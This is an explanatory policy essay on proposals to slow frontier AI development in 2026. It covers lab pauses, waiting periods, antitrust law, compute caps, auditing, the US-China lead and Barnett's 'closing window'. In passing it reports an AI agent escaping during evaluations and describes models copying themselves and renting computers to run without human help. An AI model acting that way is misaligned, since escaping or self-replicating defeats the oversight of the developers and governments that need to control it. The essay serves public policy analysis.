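These pauses went much further than developers had been willing to go in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory did. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July. Altman did say in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter.

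The next large appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", came from the developers' own staff and was published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

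The statement's signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement didn't ask anyone to pause, which made it easier to sign than the 2023 letter, and it committed the signatories' employers to nothing. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it a week later (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

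Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities would help. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American companies of "fearmongering".

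Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eight days after the essay, OpenAI was still running the tests that led to its September pause.

A second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November with principles for legislation. By early December, Amodei was proposing that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits on frontier AI, but it attributes the waiting period only to Amodei.

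### What the interval would do

The interval wouldn't stop training, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In an interval of *D* days, the developer does work that would have taken only *D*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *D* × (1 − 1/*s*) days:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Time lost in 60 days | Time lost in 90 days |
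|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 48 days | 72 days |

The interval would therefore slow progress only slightly while each model helped modestly with research, but much more if AI began to accelerate its own development. It would also need a good definition of a new model, because otherwise a developer could present each advance as an update to the old one.

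### The White House response

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies were trying to shape regulation for their own benefit. The objection is fair for audits, which a small company could struggle to afford, but less convincing for the interval, which would slow the leading developers first and give followers time to catch up.

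President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" while it led China. The administration has since reached a non-binding agreement with the developers. On 3 December they set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. A developer could meet all of these deadlines without slowing its training.

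### Competition and investors

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by defecting, even though all would be better off cooperating.

If effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a developer that made no progress for six weeks while its rival continued would fall behind by a factor of about 1.27. Anthropic should fall behind by less, because its research continues and it can still add chips.

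OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed down without waiting for a binding agreement, so competition evidently allows pauses of a few weeks. It is much less clear whether it would allow pauses of several months. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, OpenAI's July pause was probably too short, since an agent got out again about six weeks after the pause ended. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists market pressure among the factors that will determine how long such efforts last.

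Investors could add to that pressure, especially at OpenAI, which needs to raise more money. But a planned pause would cost relatively little. Anthropic spends about $4.5 billion on six weeks of computing, or 2% of the money it had after its share offering, and it would lose that much only if every chip stood idle, including those serving customers. Outside shareholders also lack the votes to overrule the managers.

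### Antitrust law

Developers could agree to pause together so that none loses ground to the others, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule that a deal between competitors to produce less is illegal without considering its benefits. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, executives face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

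A safety motive might not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful.

A developer can legally pause on its own and say so publicly, and rivals can then make their own decisions. The antitrust risk rises when one company makes its pause conditional on a promise from another. A shared safety standard is easier to defend than a shared production schedule, because courts often weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition.

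On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But a letter from legislators does not protect companies from antitrust claims. For that, they would need something more formal, such as an act of Congress.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers another route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement for national defence, and it doesn't expire with most of the Act. The government used it in the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate, but that agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The administration would also have to argue that slower AI development helped national defence, which is close to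 the opposite of what Trump has said.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes tying a joint pause to test results. Developers would evaluate their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, and would notify the other developers, which would pause their own similar models. Work would resume once the developers had analysed the problem and met agreed safety thresholds.

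The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor would avoid some antitrust concerns because it could pass on warnings without direct contact between rivals.

This kind of pause is easier to justify than a general one because it responds to a specific finding and has a condition for ending. But the proposal doesn't define how dangerous a capability must be, or how similar another model must be, for that model's developer to stop, so commercial rivals could argue about both for months.

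When OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking ability, it told the public and slowed its own work, but no agreement required anyone else to respond. The July incident happened during the kind of evaluation that the scheme uses as its first step, so developers would have to secure the tests before relying on them. The scheme would also have to treat incidents as triggers, alongside test scores.

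### What safety frameworks promise

Several developers had already published conditions under which they would stop:

| Developer | Version | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Pause training if safety measures can't keep up with capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready |
| Meta | February 2025 | Stop developing a model that poses a critical risk it can't reduce |
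| OpenAI | April 2025 | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Developers' promises to pause are weaker than they look, since each company judges its own models and can rewrite its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a narrower one that depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. It argued that stopping while others continued wouldn't make the world safer.

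Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's commitment. The company paused much of the work but let some Astra training continue under the stricter security it had just defined. That fits the wording of the 2025 framework, although OpenAI both wrote the new safeguards and decided they were good enough. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

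California's SB 53 gives the promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The maximum penalty for a violation is about what Anthropic spends on computing in 13 minutes. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### Staff who refuse the work

Employees can slow a project by refusing to work on it or by protesting against it. In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature. After thousands of employees protested that year against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google decided not to renew its contract for the project.

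Employees protesting at the frontier developers in 2026 have mostly made statements or resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over fears that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. By mid-August, four senior people who had worked on ethics or safety had recently left OpenAI, though not necessarily in protest. When people like this resign, the company loses some of those most likely to argue for a pause.

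In 2023, OpenAI staff helped bring Sam Altman back by threatening to leave, which shows how much power staff have when they act together. A refusal to train a model would need similar support among the relatively few people who can run frontier training. It would work better now than later, because coding agents are taking over more of the research and could eventually keep a training run going without the staff who refused.

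## Checking compliance, and how long one country can slow alone

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, each chose which work to stop. A government ordering a slowdown would have to define the forbidden work and check that nobody was doing it. Many people now want to "pace" AI, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

### What each rule would forbid

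The simplest rule is a cap on training compute. In Barnett's version, governments ban training runs above a set number of operations, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the cap easier to evade. An auditor would count the chips at each site and check how long they ran a single job.

Without the research restrictions, developers could keep experimenting below the cap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the result a software overhang. Better methods accumulate unused, then produce a sudden jump when training resumes. A rival could also steal the methods before then.

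The forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed several alternatives in its early August 2026 essay *How to pace the US frontier*. One would require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because it would leave no compute for training. People could still make existing models cheaper to run, and a developer that expected the rule could prepare training data in advance.

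A milder version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving models. Developers would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. The auditor then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods if they had to publish them, which would make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% share and work out the exceptions before raising it.

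A safety share delays new capabilities only if the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research, according to an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If it comes from compute that would have served customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates.

Another rule would let developers use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a longer version of the waiting period Amodei proposes. An auditor would check which model each internal job used and whether the job was AI research. Developers could still use older models to help train new ones.

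The most flexible rule is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. The AI Futures Project bases that figure on three companies and an 18-month period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At 1% each per month, the combined risk over the period is about 42%, compared with an assumed 75% at full speed. But a slowdown would lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a combined risk of about 60%, so regulators would have to lower the ceiling as the period grew.

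Nobody has shown that assessors can measure such a risk to within a few percentage points. A hostile government could also pressure them to fail a company it disliked. A compute share is safer from such abuse because it applies equally to every developer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that scored better than a set level until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, but that developers could game it. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text, and so could stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would also miss progress made after pretraining.

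| Rule | What an auditor checks | Technical preparation | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chips at each site, length of each run | Weeks for the largest sites | Experiments and better algorithms |
| All compute for customers | That no internal jobs are running | Days to weeks | Efficiency work by people |
| 70% customers, 25% safety | What each job is for, and what gets published | Months | Research on the remaining 5%, and any spillover from safety work |
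| Only models at least nine months old in AI research | Which model each research job uses | Months | Research by people and older models |
| Risk ceiling | Safeguards, incidents and plans | Probably a year or more | Anything the assessors judge safe enough |
| Perplexity limit | Test scores of new models | Weeks to months | Reinforcement learning and other later training |

The preparation times are rough judgements and don't account for the law. The AI Futures Project says the US government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. That may be technically possible, but no American statute clearly authorises any of these rules.

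### Who would do the checking

Lifland argues that nearly every design needs an auditor to confirm that the computers they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers log every job with its owner, chip type, hours, model and data. Software and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. In the full version, the company publishes the totals every two weeks and an outside auditor verifies them. The company might also describe 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not improving capabilities. Extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reported using 15% of its compute to improve capabilities might be using 21%, which is 40% more than it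 reported.

A developer could also use computers it doesn't declare, for example by paying another company to run its experiments. To detect this, auditors could compare the developer's declared compute with chipmakers' sales records and with electricity use. OpenAI and Anthropic would be relatively easy to check, since they rent almost all their computers and their cloud providers keep separate billing records.

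*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) found that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres. Placing auditors inside companies would first take significant work, and controls built into the chips didn't yet exist even as working prototypes.

Companies have since given some evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

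These evaluators study safety and aren't known to audit how the companies use their compute. But an evaluator who can already read a company's internal records could start checking its compute much sooner than a new government inspector could. The main weakness is that the access is voluntary. A company that wanted to break a rule could end the arrangement first, so a binding slowdown would need a law requiring companies to maintain the auditors' access.

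### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several rules with its own forecasting model, described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The figures for waiting periods and the pretraining delay come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the estimate for the compute cap comes from Larsen and Dean.

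| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, but research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before new models can help with AI research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
| At most 15% of compute for improving capabilities | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

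The first row describes what Anthropic did this autumn. The effect is small because researchers keep improving their methods while the run is on hold, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic also plans to try the 14-day wait. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which is a generous assumption.

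A different formula gives a rough check on the last row. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its previous pace if labour stayed the same. But AI agents do much of the labour, and they need compute too. If labour fell in the same proportion as compute, progress would slow to about 23% of its previous pace.

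At those speeds, a one-year delay means that the intelligence explosion was otherwise between 4 and 13 months away. The AI Futures Project expects it soon, with a median date of July 2027 for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Others have reached much later dates with similar models. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result has real value, and predicts February 2029. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate, its date moves to June 2027.

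A waiting period does little unless AI speeds up its own development, so people who doubt this will happen soon may find the rule easier to accept. A compute cap would slow research immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore prefer using both if politics allows.

### How long the American lead would last

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

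The AI Futures Project expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. That is longer than the current gap of four to eight months because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and there would be no new ones to learn from. Closing that gap in a year implies that China, working alone, would progress at a third to two thirds of the current frontier's speed.

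The United States could also slow down without stopping. Suppose its lead is *L* months of progress at today's American pace, and that China moves at a fraction *c* of that pace and the United States at a fraction *f*. The lead then lasts *L* / (*c* − *f*) months. If the lead is six months and China moves at half that pace, the lead lasts 12 months if the United States stops and 24 if it continues at a quarter of today's pace. The second figure is probably too high, because China would move faster with newer American models to learn from.

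Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in months understates the American advantage, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and compute will matter more as AI takes over research. Epoch AI's figures suggest a ratio closer to seven, which is still large.

But a strict rule would shrink the advantage. If the five American developers could use only 15% of their 6.1 million H100-equivalents to improve capabilities, they would have about 0.9 million for that work. China had roughly 2 million for all purposes at the end of 2025. It couldn't devote all of them to one project without shutting down most of its AI services, but a government determined to catch up could devote a large share. The Americans could return the rest of their chips to research within days if China got close, which is a good reason to monitor Chinese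 progress closely during a slowdown.

### Distillation and stolen models

The estimate of a year depends heavily on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two are right, China would catch up sooner after an American halt, perhaps in little more than the four to eight months it is behind.

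A rule that reserved most compute for customers would make more answers available to copy. But those answers would come from ageing models, and Chinese developers would learn less from them as their own models caught up.

Theft could erase the lead at any time. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in 80 seconds. If American weights are this easy to steal, racing ahead gains very little. A developer that slowed down and used the time to improve its security might even end up with a longer lead.

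### China's levers and the talks with Washington

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls which AI services can reach the Chinese public. Under rules from 2023, developers of many of these services must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Like the EU's AI Act, these rules exempt research on models that aren't yet available to the public.

Chinese officials need less legal authority to act than American ones, as the closure of the bitcoin mines showed. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency behind the formal mining ban, also directs data centre construction, and state companies run the electricity grid. The Commerce Ministry controls technology exports. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration stopped it from registering new users,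 and registrations didn't resume until January 2023. China's leaders could probably halt training at Alibaba or DeepSeek within days of deciding to.

The Chinese government's public position on AI has become more cautious since September 2026, when its foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering. On 3 November, the planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that month warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The government has not publicly proposed a limit on training. Its most concrete proposal was a draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies, released on 16 October. The list would restrict deploying some Chinese models abroad, so it could also make it harder for Chinese companies to train models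 in Southeast Asia.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September. Both governments said they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

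Neither step limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. A channel could still help if an AI system escaped control, because each side could tell the other that it was dealing with an accident and not launching an attack.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research first and use the time to negotiate an agreement, because making advanced AI safe will take many more years than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project warns that if the two governments agreed before their inspectors were ready, each might have to shut down most of its chips to convince the other that it was complying.

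### Barnett's closing window

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways this could happen and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | Tampering with monitors |
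| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods | Training across many sites; failed research bans | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that runs by itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Hardware is hard to monitor partly because smuggled chips leave few records. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips or keep them in secret military sites. New production is easier to monitor while so few factories make AI chips, but a new manufacturing method could change that. Even chips in known data centres would be hard to control if their owners could fool the monitors. In that case, governments could disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, although they would also lose the use of existing models.

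A limit on training weakens as methods improve. In the earlier example, a run of Grok 4's size takes 100,000 H100s about 145 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 1,000 H100s could match the result in the same time after about four years. At Barnett's upper figure of 60 times a year, that would happen in less than 14 months. Developers could also spread a run over many small sites, or make models more capable by letting them work longer on each question. Banning the research behind these methods might fail because researchers can move abroad or work in secret state programmes, and AI might eventually do the research itself.

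A dangerous model is a more permanent problem because training leaves copies on many machines, and no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. If the weights became public, a small cluster could run the model. A model that could rent computers and copy itself might keep running without human help.

The political problems could make governments unwilling to act at all. Voters may come to depend on AI, and companies may use their growing wealth to lobby against limits. Rival states could refuse inspections or doubt that anyone would punish cheating. A US–China war would end talks. If more countries developed frontier AI, more governments would have to agree to limits.

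Barnett admits that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, and so recommends cheap preparation now. Governments could require chips to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

Choussat and Khoja (2026) give the best reply in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, although they don't mention Barnett. They argue that countries can verify a slowdown without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, code and computing logs, most of which the companies already keep. Chipmakers' sales records would help reveal hidden sites. The United States and Russia accepted similar visits to count each other's nuclear warheads.

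Inspectors would learn a company's secrets, but Choussat and Khoja think rival governments can steal most of those anyway. Their argument is more convincing for research ideas than for model weights, which a company can protect more tightly.

Their plan addresses much of Barnett's concern about monitoring large data centres. Recent politics also counts against the idea that governments are steadily losing the ability to act. American voters backed local limits on data centres in November, and the heads of leading developers have asked for a slower pace. But inspectors can't stop better algorithms from making small, hidden clusters more useful, or recall a model that someone has already copied. The first problem matters much less for a slowdown of a few months than for one meant to last a decade.
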